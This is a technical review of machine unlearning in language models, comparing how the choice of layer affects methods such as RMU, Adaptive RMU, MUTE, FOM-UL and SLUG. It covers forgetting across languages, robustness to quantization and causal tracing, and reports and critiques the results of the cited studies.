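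The argument applies at any layer ℓ. If training reaches its target at layer 30, the later layers receive no information about the question, so they cannot produce the answer, whether the model stored it in layer 5 or layer 25. When RMU fails at some depth, the most likely reason is that training didn't move the hidden states to the target.

### Hidden states that outgrow the target

Dang and colleagues observed this when they varied ℓ from 3 to 31 in Zephyr-7B while keeping c at 6.5. (They appear to count layers from 0, which would make layer 31 the last of 32.) RMU was effective at layers 3 to 10 and ineffective from layer 11 onwards.

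The boundary coincides with a change in the length of the hidden states. In the early layers, the hidden states of forget examples began shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training. In the middle and later layers, they began longer than 6.5, their length did not change, and the forget loss never converged.

Dang and colleagues don't fully explain why training can lengthen a hidden state but not shorten it. A plausible reason is that a layer can only add to the hidden state it receives from earlier layers. Suppose that hidden state has length 2 and the updated layers add a vector of length 6.5 at right angles to it. The sum points 73 degrees away from the original direction. If the hidden state has length 40, the same addition turns it by only 9 degrees. To reach the target then, the updated layers would have to cancel almost everything the earlier layers contributed, which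 differs for every token.

In a second measurement, Dang and colleagues added a fixed perturbation to the average hidden state of the forget examples and found that deeper layers reacted to it less. This also suggests that deeper layers need a stronger perturbation. Their formula for the ideal c is harder to accept because they derive it by minimizing the change in the upper layers' output, whereas forgetting requires that output to change.

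Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, ties the length of the target to the original model's hidden state for the same example:

$$\text{target}(x) = \beta\,\left\|h^{(\ell)}_{\text{frozen}}(x)\right\|\,u$$

They tried values of 2, 3, 5 and 10 for β and report results for 5, so the target is always five times as long as the hidden state it replaces. The loss layer and the three updated layers are the same as before. The method adds almost no computation, because the program can compute each length once and store it. Researchers still have to tune β by hand, but they no longer have to search for a new c at every layer.

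At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, where RMU already worked, Adaptive RMU brought a modest gain. Accuracy on the biology questions was 63.7% for the original model, 28.8% after RMU and 23.7% after Adaptive RMU. MMLU accuracy was 58.1%, 56.8% and 55.0%, respectively. Across layers 11 to 31, Adaptive RMU lowered biology accuracy by an average of 15.6 points more than RMU did, and cybersecurity accuracy by 9.6 points more.

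### Adaptive RMU layer by layer

Dang and colleagues also ran Adaptive RMU on three other models. The first number in each cell of the table below is accuracy on the biology questions after unlearning, which should fall to about 25%. The second is MMLU accuracy, which should stay the same.

| Loss layer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral-7B | Yi-6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.2 / 62.0 | 67.3 / 58.7 | 64.8 / 60.0 |
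| 3 | 46.4 / 60.7 | 28.0 / 54.5 | 65.0 / 60.1 |
| 5 | 28.2 / 59.7 | 27.6 / 54.9 | 35.2 / 59.4 |
| 7 | 29.3 / 60.0 | 26.3 / 55.7 | 26.1 / 56.5 |
| 8 | 33.7 / 60.1 | 24.5 / 47.3 | 63.3 / 59.9 |
| 10 | 65.1 / 61.8 | 26.1 / 47.4 | 27.1 / 53.7 |
| 13 | 65.2 / 61.5 | 37.7 / 55.9 | 26.0 / 57.0 |
| 17 | 35.5 / 61.3 | 27.4 / 56.7 | 30.3 / 45.4 |
| 19 | 41.1 / 61.3 | 38.4 / 56.2 | 27.1 / 56.7 |
| 20 | 60.8 / 61.9 | 45.7 / 57.6 | 31.9 / 58.2 |
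| 21 | 33.7 / 60.8 | 42.0 / 58.1 | 41.0 / 59.3 |
| 24 | 56.7 / 61.5 | 61.1 / 58.2 | 53.2 / 59.7 |
| 27 | 70.0 / 62.0 | 63.2 / 58.6 | 39.0 / 59.4 |
| 30 | 67.0 / 61.5 | 61.0 / 58.3 | 40.5 / 59.7 |
| 31 | 70.4 / 62.1 | 66.0 / 58.2 | 64.8 / 60.1 |

Dang and colleagues describe Adaptive RMU as effective with most layers. If "effective" means lowering biology accuracy below 40%, it was effective at 17 of the 29 layers they tried in Yi-6B and 16 in Mistral-7B, but only eight in Llama 3 8B. In all three models, it worked well at some layer between 5 and 9 and had almost no effect at layer 31.

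The results between those points vary too much from layer to layer to show where the models store biology knowledge. In Yi-6B, accuracy was 26.1% with layer 7, 63.3% with layer 8 and 26.2% with layer 9. The run at layer 7 updated layers 5 to 7 and the run at layer 8 updated layers 6 to 8, so they shared two of their three layers. Llama 3 8B shows a similar jump between layers 20 and 21. The location of the knowledge can't change that abruptly, so the differences more likely come from training. A single β may suit some layers much better than others.

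The retain set can matter more than depth. Dang and colleagues normally used Wikipedia text to protect the model's other abilities. When they replaced it with the WMDP retain sets, which include general biology papers, Adaptive RMU had almost no effect at most layers of Zephyr-7B. The main exceptions were layers 6 and 10, where biology accuracy was 28.1% and 29.6%, but MMLU accuracy also dropped to about 30%. Dang and colleagues point out that the WMDP forget and retain sets share much of their vocabulary, so the forget and retain terms pull similar texts in opposite directions.

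They also trained Zephyr-7B to forget economics, law and physics questions from MMLU. Applying RMU at layer 7 lowered accuracy on all three subjects to between 23% and 27%, but it also lowered accuracy on the remaining subjects from 58.9% to 39.4%. Applying it at layer 21 also brought the three subjects to about chance, but accuracy on the remaining subjects fell further, to 30.3%. With a rescaled target, RMU can therefore disrupt answers when applied well above the middle of the model, but preserving other knowledge is harder there.

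### Layers 2 and 30 in seven languages

Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu tested whether a model that forgets something in English also forgets it in German or Hindi. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 203 high-school chemistry questions (the forget set) and 2,000 history and law questions (the retain set), both in seven languages. They then made it forget the chemistry using only the English, Spanish and Portuguese versions, and tested it in those three languages and in German, French, Hindi and Italian.

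Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the English chemistry questions from 12% to 86%. The starting accuracy is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected form before fine-tuning. A perfectly unlearned model would therefore score closer to 12% than 25% on this test.

The RMU runs computed the loss on one layer and updated only that layer. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the averages cover all seven languages.

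| Updated layer | Chemistry, English | Chemistry, average | History and law, English | History and law, German | History and law, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 74.9 | 84 | 58 | 59.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 63 | 1 | 21.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.1 | 75 | 35 | 44.6 |
| 9 | 2 | 1.3 | 77 | 49 | 54.7 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.0 | 79 | 56 | 57.3 |
| 30 | 86 | 74.0 | 84 | 58 | 59.1 |

Applying the loss at layer 2 made the model lose the chemistry in every language, along with nearly all its history and law in German, Hindi and Italian. Applying it at layer 30 removed nothing. At layers 9 and 16, the model lost almost all the chemistry and kept good utility, including in the four languages missing from the unlearning data.

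Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu explain the collapse at layer 2 by saying that early layers hold basic representations that all languages need. Their results with a different method make this doubtful as a general rule. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO that drops the frozen reference model and divides the log-probability of an answer by its length |y|:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

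Here σ is the logistic function, and γ is a margin that sets how unlikely the answer should become. The loss is computed at the output, and training again updates only one layer. With SimNPO at layer 2, chemistry accuracy averaged 0.7%, while accuracy on German history and law fell only from 58% to 51%. At layer 3, accuracy averaged 0.6% on chemistry and 60.4% on history and law, the latter slightly higher than before unlearning.

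The damage at layer 2 therefore seems to come from combining RMU with a very early layer. RMU can separate the texts it should push towards the random vector from other texts only by using the hidden state at its own layer. At layer 2, that state probably contains little about whether a German sentence concerns chemistry or law, and the retain term protects only English, Spanish and Portuguese. As a result, RMU may have pushed away German text of every kind. This is an inference, since Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu did not examine which texts moved.

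### Choosing layers where languages converge

Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu choose a layer in advance by looking for the part of the model where a question has a similar representation in every language. Their method, MUTE, uses two measures.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) asks whether the questions relate to one another in the same way in two languages. For each language, the researchers make a table of how similar every question's hidden state is to every other question's. If K is the table for English and L the one for German, then

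$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L, L)}}$$

where HSIC centers both tables, multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products. CKA is high if questions that are close together in English are also close together in German. The score for a layer is the average over all pairs of languages.

The second measure detects clustering by language. It is the average similarity between two different questions in the same language minus the average similarity between two different questions in different languages. A result near zero means a question's language hardly affects where its hidden state lies.

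A layer qualifies if its CKA is above the model's average and its clustering score is at most α times the lowest score of any layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, with α = 2.5, layers 8 to 23 qualify. For RMU and SimNPO, MUTE then selects the earliest layer where CKA peaks, layer 9.

Layer 9 worked well, and it didn't depend on the choice of training languages. With German, French and Italian in place of English, Spanish and Portuguese, average accuracy was again about 1% on chemistry and 54% on history and law. But the experiments don't show that the selection rule is the reason:

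- In Llama 3.1 8B, RMU did better at layer 16 than at layer 9 on both averages, and SimNPO did about as well at layer 3, outside the qualifying range, as at layer 9.
- In Qwen 2.5 7B, layers 19 to 24 qualify, and MUTE picks layer 19. RMU there lowered average chemistry accuracy from 42.6% to 15.8%. At layer 12, which does not qualify, accuracy fell to 1.6%, while history and law accuracy was only about 1.6 points lower than with layer 19. Layer 23, which the researchers present as an example of a layer that is too deep, lies inside the qualifying range.
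- In BLOOM-7b1, layer 15 qualifies and layer 2 does not. Both gave almost complete forgetting, but average history and law accuracy was 4.0% with layer 15 and 6.0% with layer 2. The model had scored only 7.8% to begin with, so this comparison has little weight.
- SLUG, the third method, takes a single large gradient step on the attention weights of one layer. At layer 9 of Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced every score to zero, including history and law.

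The researchers also set α separately for each model, from 1.5 to 4.4, and recommend looking at the curves before choosing it. With α = 2 instead of 2.5, the range in Llama 3.1 8B shrinks to layers 8 to 17 and no longer includes layer 20, the one they selected for SLUG. Despite these objections, the results still support a looser finding that editing one layer in the first half of the model can make it forget in languages that the training did not cover.

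Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu also tested a version of uniform selection by applying gradient ascent to all layers, using the same three languages. A high learning rate brought average chemistry accuracy down to 1% but cut history and law accuracy to 20%. A lower rate preserved history and law, but chemistry accuracy stayed at 56%. MUTE with RMU achieved 1% on chemistry and 55% on history and law. These results don't show that changing one layer is better than changing all of them, because RMU has a term that protects the retain set, which plain gradient ascent lacks. A fair test would have applied RMU or SimNPO to all layers.

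### What failed at layer 30

Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu argue that the method fails at layer 30 because the knowledge is stored in earlier layers, which have already retrieved it by that depth, so changing layer 30 can't erase it. That may be true, but changing layer 30 could still have lowered accuracy without erasing the knowledge. If RMU had moved the hidden states at layer 30 to a random vector, it would have destroyed the retrieved answer, and English accuracy could not have stayed at 86%.

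The other figures suggest that training barely changed the model's behavior. Average chemistry accuracy moved by less than one point, and history and law accuracy stayed the same to the percentage point in all seven languages. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu found with the logit lens that the average probability of the correct English chemistry answer was 29.39% before the edit and 29.42% after it. They take this as evidence that the knowledge was still there, but changing layer 30 cannot affect the hidden state of any layer below it, so readings from those layers would have stayed the same whether or not the edit worked.

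An unsuitable target length could explain the failure. The researchers say they scaled the random vector to the typical magnitude of hidden states, but they give no number and don't say whether they recalculated it for each layer. They chose their settings at the target layer and reused them at all other depths. In further runs at deep layers, they varied the learning rate, regularization strength and number of steps, but not the target length. If they used a target length suited to layer 9 at every depth, layer 30 would have had the same problem that Dang and colleagues found with c = 6.5.

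Target length is probably only part of the explanation. Adaptive RMU rescales the target, but applying it to layer 30 of Llama 3 8B still left biology accuracy at 67.0%, compared with 71.2% in the original model. SimNPO has no random target, yet English chemistry accuracy was still 81% after an update to layer 30, and 88% with SLUG.

A better guess is that changing so few layers this late in the model has too little effect at the settings used. By layer 30, the hidden state is the sum of about 30 updates, and a single layer has to outweigh the rest. That would take larger weight changes than at layer 9, and none of these experiments tuned all the settings for layer 30. Late layers can sometimes work, since Adaptive RMU at layer 30 lowered Yi-6B's biology accuracy from 64.8% to 40.5%.

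None of these studies tested this explanation directly. A direct test would be to run RMU at layer 30 with a rescaled target and a learning rate tuned for that layer, and report the final forget loss. If the loss stayed high, training would have failed to reach the target. If the loss fell and the model still answered correctly, the account of RMU above would be at least partly wrong.

### A study in which the last layer did best

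Tang and Khanna add a term to existing unlearning methods that separates forget examples from retain examples inside the model. They call it CLReg, for contrastive representation regularization. For each forget question, they average the hidden states of its tokens at a chosen layer to get one vector, z. They do the same for a paraphrase of the question (z⁺) and for a set of retain examples (z⁻). The term rewards the model when z is more similar to the paraphrase than to the retain examples:

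$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} = -\frac{2\tau}{B_f B_r}\sum_{i,j}\log\sigma\left(\frac{s(z_i, z_i^{+}) - s(z_i, z_j^{-})}{\tau}\right)$$

Here s is the cosine similarity, τ controls how sharply the term reacts to small differences, and B_f and B_r are the numbers of forget and retain examples. Tang and Khanna add the term to an ordinary retain loss and to NPO or SimNPO, which cause the forgetting by acting on the model's output. Unlike RMU, the term doesn't send forget examples to a random point.

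They tested the term at five depths in Llama 3.1 8B, using TOFU. Their label "Last 4" seems to mean the fourth layer from the output, which is layer 29 of 32. The table converts these labels to layer numbers. The forget score measures how far the model has moved from the fine-tuned model towards one that never saw the forget set. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the forget score and utility. The first row gives the results without the added term.

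| Layer of the added term | SimNPO: forget score | SimNPO: utility | SimNPO: overall | NPO: forget score | NPO: utility | NPO: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.911 | 0.673 | 0.774 | 0.837 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| 32 | 0.972 | 0.698 | 0.813 | 0.870 | 0.685 | 0.766 |
| 29 | 0.868 | 0.679 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.661 | 0.730 |
| 26 | 0.957 | 0.670 | 0.788 | 0.849 | 0.643 | 0.732 |
| 23 | 0.996 | 0.673 | 0.803 | 0.863 | 0.653 | 0.743 |
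| 20 | 0.999 | 0.660 | 0.795 | 0.855 | 0.667 | 0.750 |

Applying the term at the last layer worked best with both methods. Layer 29 was the worst choice, worse than leaving the term out, and the overall score then improved towards layers 23 and 20. With SimNPO, the forget score was highest at layer 20, the earliest layer tested. Tang and Khanna conclude that performance degrades as they move the term to earlier layers, and suggest that unlearning is most effective in later ones, but below the last layer their results mostly follow the opposite trend.

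Layer 32's lead over layer 23 with SimNPO is also small, at about 0.01. When Tang and Khanna repeated the layer 32 setup from publicly released checkpoints, they got 0.797 instead of 0.813. They also changed the starting model, so noise may not explain the whole drop, but the result suggests caution about differences of around 0.01.

A high forget score does not guarantee sensible output either. A gibberish classifier was applied to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to forget questions. The average probability that an answer was clean text was 0.87 with plain SimNPO and 0.59 with the added term at its normal strength. Tang and Khanna acknowledge that they cannot use their score to distinguish an unusable answer from a well-forgotten one.

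They support the choice of late layers by citing Hong and colleagues' *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning*, which they read as showing that high-level knowledge is concentrated in those layers. But Hong and colleagues traced where unlearning takes effect, which is not necessarily where the knowledge is stored.

The different losses explain much of the apparent conflict with the RMU studies. Dang and colleagues move the whole RMU objective to layer 30 and update only three layers. Tang and Khanna move only an added term, while SimNPO or NPO is still computed at the output and updates every layer. The added term can change the whole model when applied at layer 32, but only layers 1 to 20 when applied at layer 20. Their best setting is therefore the one in which the added term can change the most layers, and the set of weights updated is closer to uniform selection than to head selection.

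The kind of knowledge may matter too. TOFU's forget and retain sets both consist of short questions about invented authors, so the model has to distinguish particular authors from other authors. Chemistry differs from history and law in subject and vocabulary, so a model can probably tell them apart in earlier layers. Unlike the other two, the WMDP material comes from the model's original training. Of the three groups, only Dang and colleagues, in their MMLU runs, varied the depth while running the same loss on more than one of these kinds of knowledge. Tang and Khanna never placed their term below layer 20, so they did not test layers 5 to 9, where RMU worked best in Llama 3 8B.

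## Choosing layers from gradient sizes

Testing an unlearning method separately at every depth takes many training runs, whereas a few passes through the model give a gradient-based score for every layer before any weight changes. But these scores are easy to misread. In one test on an image model, choosing a layer by the size of its forget gradient did more damage than choosing one at random. Newer methods therefore also use the gradient on the retain set.

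### What a gradient measures

The gradient of a layer describes how the loss responds to very small changes in that layer's weights. If g_ℓ is the gradient and Δθ_ℓ is the change, then

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx g_\ell \cdot \Delta\theta_\ell, \qquad |g_\ell \cdot \Delta\theta_\ell| \le \|g_\ell\|\,\|\Delta\theta_\ell\|$$

For weight changes of equal length, a layer whose gradient has length 9 can change the loss up to three times as much as a layer whose gradient has length 3. Gradient size therefore helps an engineer who wants to disrupt an answer with small edits, but it is a poor guide to how much knowledge a layer stores.

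Gradients shrink as the model gives the correct token a higher probability. Backpropagation starts at the token scores, where the gradient of the prediction loss for the correct token equals that token's probability minus 1. If the model gives the correct token, "1948", a probability of 0.999, this gradient is only −0.001, and the gradients in all the layers below shrink with it. At a probability of 0.5, it is −0.5. A fact the model has only partly learned can therefore produce much larger gradients than one it has learned well, and a gradient average over the forget set mostly reflects the facts it has learned least well.

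Gradients also depend on how a layer's weights are scaled, so two layers that compute the same function can get different scores. Suppose a layer has two weights, a and b, and turns an input x into abx. With a = 1 and b = 4, the output is 4x, and at x = 1 the gradient of the output with respect to the weights has entries of 4 and 1 and a length of about 4.1. With a = b = 2, the output is still 4x, but the gradient's length at x = 1 is only about 2.8.

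### Dividing by the retain gradient

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, compare each layer's gradient on the forget set with its gradient on the retain set. Their method, FOM-UL, scores layer ℓ as

$$\mathrm{Sig}(\ell) = \frac{\|\nabla_{\theta_\ell}\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}\|_2}{\|\nabla_{\theta_\ell}\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}\|_2 + \varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A four-layer model shows the effect:

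| Layer | Forget gradient | Retain gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 1.0 |

Ranking layers by the ratio picks layer 3, where an edit can affect the forget set more for each unit of risk to the rest. Ranking by the forget gradient alone would pick layer 4, which is just as sensitive to the retain set, probably because it sits next to the output and affects every token the model produces. Guo and colleagues, whose knowledge density measure uses only the forget gradient, saw a similar surge in the last two layers and had to exclude them by hand.

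The ratio can also be misleading. A layer with a forget gradient of 0.1 and a retain gradient of 0.01 would have a ratio of 10, higher than any of the four layers in the table, although editing it would barely affect either loss. The retain gradient also measures the slope of the retain loss only at the starting point. If earlier training has brought that loss close to a minimum, the slope is close to zero in every layer, however much damage a larger step would do. Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical justification holds only for small steps.

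### How FOM-UL adds layers

The selection works as follows:

1. Compute the ratio for every layer of the original model, using a fixed sample of forget and retain examples.
2. Keep the layers whose ratio exceeds a threshold τ. If more than k layers pass, keep the k highest.
3. Freeze all other layers and train the selected ones.
4. Measure how much the model still remembers. If it is too much, add the layer with the next-highest ratio and train again.

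The program does not recompute the ranking between rounds. Training combines gradient difference with a term that pushes the model's predictions on forget prompts away from the original model's. All the losses use the model's output.

Ranjan and colleagues suggest, as an example, stopping once the verbatim memorization score falls below 0.05. Their best result on Llama 3.2 1B is equivalent to 0.124 on the same scale, so the procedure must have stopped for another reason, such as reaching the maximum number of epochs.

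It is also unclear how much of a selected layer FOM-UL changes. Ranjan and colleagues write that they train only some of the layer's weight matrices, but they report a total of 7 million trained parameters for Llama 2 7B, where even the smallest attention or feed-forward matrix has almost 17 million.

### Results by depth and number of layers

Ranjan and colleagues varied the layer selection on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, using facts from TOFU. The memorization score measures how closely the model's text matches the forgotten text, and the utility score measures how well its answers match the correct ones on the retain set. Both scores run from 0 to 10.

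| Updated layers | Number | Memorization | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.80 | 2.90 |
| Late | 1 | 2.35 | 2.85 |
| Late | 2 | 1.90 | 2.89 |
| Middle to late | 4 | 1.42 | 2.91 |
| Mostly middle to late | 8 | 1.30 | 2.90 |
| Early, middle and late | 12 | 1.28 | 2.80 |
| Early only | 4 | 4.80 | 2.05 |
| FOM-UL's automatic choice | Not reported | 1.24 | 2.90 |

Going from eight layers to twelve lowered memorization by only 0.02. The table gives no spread between runs, but in the main experiments both scores of the automatic version had a standard deviation of 0.03 over three runs, so that difference is too small to distinguish from noise. The 0.10 loss in utility is small too, but it is more than three times the spread and is probably real. Since twelve layers make up three quarters of the model, this row of the table is the closest to uniform selection.

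The two four-layer rows are better evidence about depth because both involve the same number of layers, which may not be true of Guo and colleagues' comparison. Updating four early layers removed little and reduced the model's utility by almost a third. But with SimNPO, updating only layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B erased the chemistry questions and did little harm to history and law.

Changing only one late layer lowered memorization from 5.80 to 2.35. Ranjan and colleagues give the next-to-last layer as an example, which is one of the two layers Guo and colleagues excluded. KUnBR's learning rate was about 67 times lower than FOM-UL's. This fits the suspicion that head selection failed in the three-way comparison because it trained too slowly, but the two experiments also differ in other ways.

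The table doesn't show that FOM-UL succeeds because of the ratio. Showing that would require comparing it with layers chosen by forget gradient alone, or with four random layers from the upper half of the model. The automatic version also trains again each time it adds a layer, so its slightly lower score could come from longer training.

A more basic reason for caution about all these figures is that each of the seven unlearning methods has the same average scores on news articles as on the Harry Potter books, to two decimal places, on all four measures. Separate experiments on such different texts should not agree so closely.

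Other gradient studies point to the layers near the input. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, found that paragraphs a model had memorized produced larger gradients in the lower layers than other paragraphs did. They could also make the model unlearn memorized text by fine-tuning only the weights with large gradients. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that, throughout training, memorized text in the Pythia models was most sensitive to changes in the lower layers. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) contrasts the early-layer findings with an experiment in which switching off attention in the highest layers reduced verbatim recall. Reciting a paragraph word for word may depend on different layers than answering a short question about a fictitious author, so the best layers to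 change may depend on the material.

### Why larger edits might survive rounding

Ranjan and colleagues also argue that concentrating the edits in a few layers makes them more likely to survive quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory. With N bits per weight, a simple scheme rounds each weight w to a multiple of a step Δ:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

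Suppose the rounding step is 0.10 and a weight starts at 0.50. If unlearning raises the weight by 0.02, to 0.52, it rounds back to 0.50 and the edit is lost. An increase of 0.08 gives 0.58, which rounds to 0.60, so the weight still changes. Four-bit steps are 16 times as large as eight-bit steps, so four-bit rounding erases many more small edits.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that models unlearned with methods that protect the retain set kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after four-bit rounding. Eight-bit rounding changed little. The researchers attribute the recovery to the very low learning rates that engineers use to protect utility. Newer papers, such as *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), still test unlearning with four-bit rounding.

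Their remedy, SURE, raises the learning rate and limits the damage by training only the modules (such as attention heads or feed-forward networks) with the largest forget gradients. With one method on the Harry Potter books, four-bit rounding raised the verbatim score from 23.8 to 75.6 out of 100. Adding SURE kept the score near 16, but utility fell from 46.5 to 35.5 after rounding. With another method, SURE reduced a truthfulness score from 35.1 to 0.2 even before rounding.

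The remedy depends on the learning rate as well as on which layers are selected. Updating fewer layers does not automatically make each edit larger, because FOM-UL trains with the AdamW optimizer, which rescales each weight's gradient separately. Each weight therefore moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, however many others are training. Updating fewer layers helps if it allows a higher learning rate or a longer run.

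Ranjan and colleagues measured the share of updated weights that moved by at least half a four-bit step. It was 5.6% for FOM-UL and 0.7% for gradient difference on the whole model. There are several problems with this evidence:

- Half a step does not guarantee survival. With a step of 0.10, a weight that moves from 0.46 to 0.54 rounds to 0.50 both times.
- The percentages have different bases. If FOM-UL updated less than an eighth of the weights, gradient difference still moved a larger number of them by half a step.
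- The same table gives FOM-UL's median movement as 1.18 half-steps. By the paper's own definitions, at least half of the weights in a typical updated layer should then have passed the half-step mark, not 5.6%.

The next table compares the scores before and after rounding, again for Llama 3.2 1B and TOFU. The LUNAR method redirects the model's hidden states on forget prompts.

| Method | Memorization: full / 8-bit / 4-bit | Utility: full / 8-bit / 4-bit |
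|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 4.24 / 5.32 / 5.94 | 2.07 / 1.94 / 1.67 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 2.06 / 3.12 / 3.68 | 2.36 / 2.04 / 2.00 |
| SURE with NPO | 1.60 / 2.06 / 2.42 | 1.96 / 1.84 / 1.80 |
| LUNAR | 1.28 / 3.14 / 3.88 | 2.06 / 1.72 / 1.70 |
| FOM-UL | 1.24 / 2.04 / 2.44 | 2.90 / 2.43 / 2.04 |

After four-bit rounding, FOM-UL and SURE have practically the same memorization score, and FOM-UL has somewhat better utility. But FOM-UL's memorization score almost doubled, while SURE's rose by about half. (The paper's text gives a figure of 1.22% for FOM-UL on Llama 3 after four-bit rounding, whereas 2.44 on this scale corresponds to 24.4%.)

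The rounding explanation also fits the table poorly. Two thirds of FOM-UL's increase had already appeared at eight bits, where the steps are small and Zhang, Wang and colleagues found little change. LUNAR recovered the most, although it trains few parameters and a larger share of its edits exceeded half a step than of NPO's.

Edits that span the whole model can survive rounding too. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) froze Llama 2 7B, trained small add-on matrices, and then merged them into the weights. They tried adding the matrices only to the attention or feed-forward parts, but adding them to all linear layers did better in a search over settings. Their learning rates were at least ten times FOM-UL's. In one run on the Harry Potter books, the score for remembered facts was 0.00 before and after four-bit rounding, although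 utility fell from 62.19 to 50.30.

This shows that robust edits don't have to be limited to a few layers, but it is weaker evidence that the add-on matrices prevent recovery. When Abitante and colleagues trained all the weights in the ordinary way, four-bit rounding usually lowered the memorization scores too, so there was little recovery to prevent.

### SLUG and the direction of the gradients

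FOM-UL compares only the lengths of the two gradients, but their directions also matter. Suppose layer A has a forget gradient of (3, 0) and a retain gradient of (0, 5). A small step along the forget gradient raises the forget loss and leaves the retain loss almost unchanged, because the two gradients are at right angles. Layer B has the same forget gradient but a retain gradient of (1, 0), so the same step raises both losses. FOM-UL's ratio of forget length to retain length is 0.6 for A and 3 for B, so it would pick B, where the step raises the retain loss more.

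Cai, Tan and Asif (2024), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, take direction into account. Their method, SLUG, gives each layer two scores:

$$\text{importance} = \frac{\|\nabla_{\theta_\ell}\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}\|_2}{\|\theta_\ell\|_2}, \qquad \text{alignment} = \cos\!\left(\nabla_{\theta_\ell}\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}},\, \nabla_{\theta_\ell}\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}\right)$$

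A "layer" here is a single weight matrix, so a transformer layer contains several. SLUG discards a matrix if another one has both higher importance and lower alignment. For each remaining matrix, it tries ten step sizes along the original forget gradient and measures the results on a small validation set. It keeps the edit with the lowest forget accuracy and breaks ties by choosing the one with the best utility.

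Most of the evidence comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The researchers made it forget individual celebrities and compared several ways of choosing the weights. Every edit in the table below reduced top-choice accuracy on the forgotten person to zero, but the damage elsewhere varied:

| Weights changed | Accuracy on everyday images (%) | Accuracy on celebrities (%) |
|---|---|---|
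| None | 60.12 | 61.38 |
| Matrix with the highest importance | 21.04 | 42.00 |
| Matrix with the lowest alignment | 31.08 | 54.16 |
| Random matrix | 33.38 | 52.90 |
| All layers | 59.70 | 53.74 |
| SLUG's choice | 59.96 | 58.32 |

On both measures, choosing the matrix with the highest importance worked worse than choosing one at random. Changing all layers did almost as well as SLUG on everyday images but hurt celebrity recognition more. SLUG's advantage may come partly from testing several candidates before choosing one.

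These results are evidence against relying on the forget gradient alone, probably in language models too. They are less informative about which depth to choose. SLUG often picked matrices in or near the last layer of CLIP's image encoder, but that encoder produces one summary of a whole picture, whereas a language model predicts one token after another. Cai and colleagues also tested LLaVA, a chatbot that can process images, and reduced its recognition of ten celebrities from 99.5% to an average of 2.8%. They edited only its image encoder, so any information about these people in the language model's weights was still there. They tested quantization only on an image generator and only with eight-bit rounding, which is a much less demanding test than four-bit rounding.

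Cai and colleagues did not test SLUG on pure language models. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu later did, but they chose the layer using their own language-based rule instead of SLUG's. The total loss of utility they saw at layer 9 therefore doesn't show how well SLUG's selection would work.

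## Causal tests of where an answer is stored and formed

Causal tests are a more direct way to find which parts of a model produce an answer than gradient sizes, which don't show this. Researchers replace a hidden state while the model is running and measure how the answer changes. Several unlearning methods have used the best-known test, causal tracing, to help choose layers, although its results predict poorly where an edit works best. A newer test transplants hidden states into a model that never learned the facts, and its designers use it to argue for a separate loss layer for every token.

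### Causal tracing in three runs

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the hidden states that matter most when a model recalls a fact. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The test runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save the hidden state at every layer and token position.
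2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" collapses.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite one hidden state, at one layer and one position, with its value from the clean run. The model then finishes the computation on its own.

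The effect of that hidden state is the probability it wins back:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Meng and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of them. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model is about to turn them into the answer.

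The researchers then restored the feed-forward and attention outputs separately. At the last token of the subject, the feed-forward effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6.

To help interpret such results, Meng and colleagues restored hidden states as before but froze the feed-forward networks at that position in their corrupted state. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring those in higher layers kept most of it. The states in the lowest layers had therefore helped only because feed-forward networks in higher layers processed them. A strong effect at layer 3 can mean that layer 3 passes on a clean copy of the subject's name and that the model looks up the fact in a higher layer.

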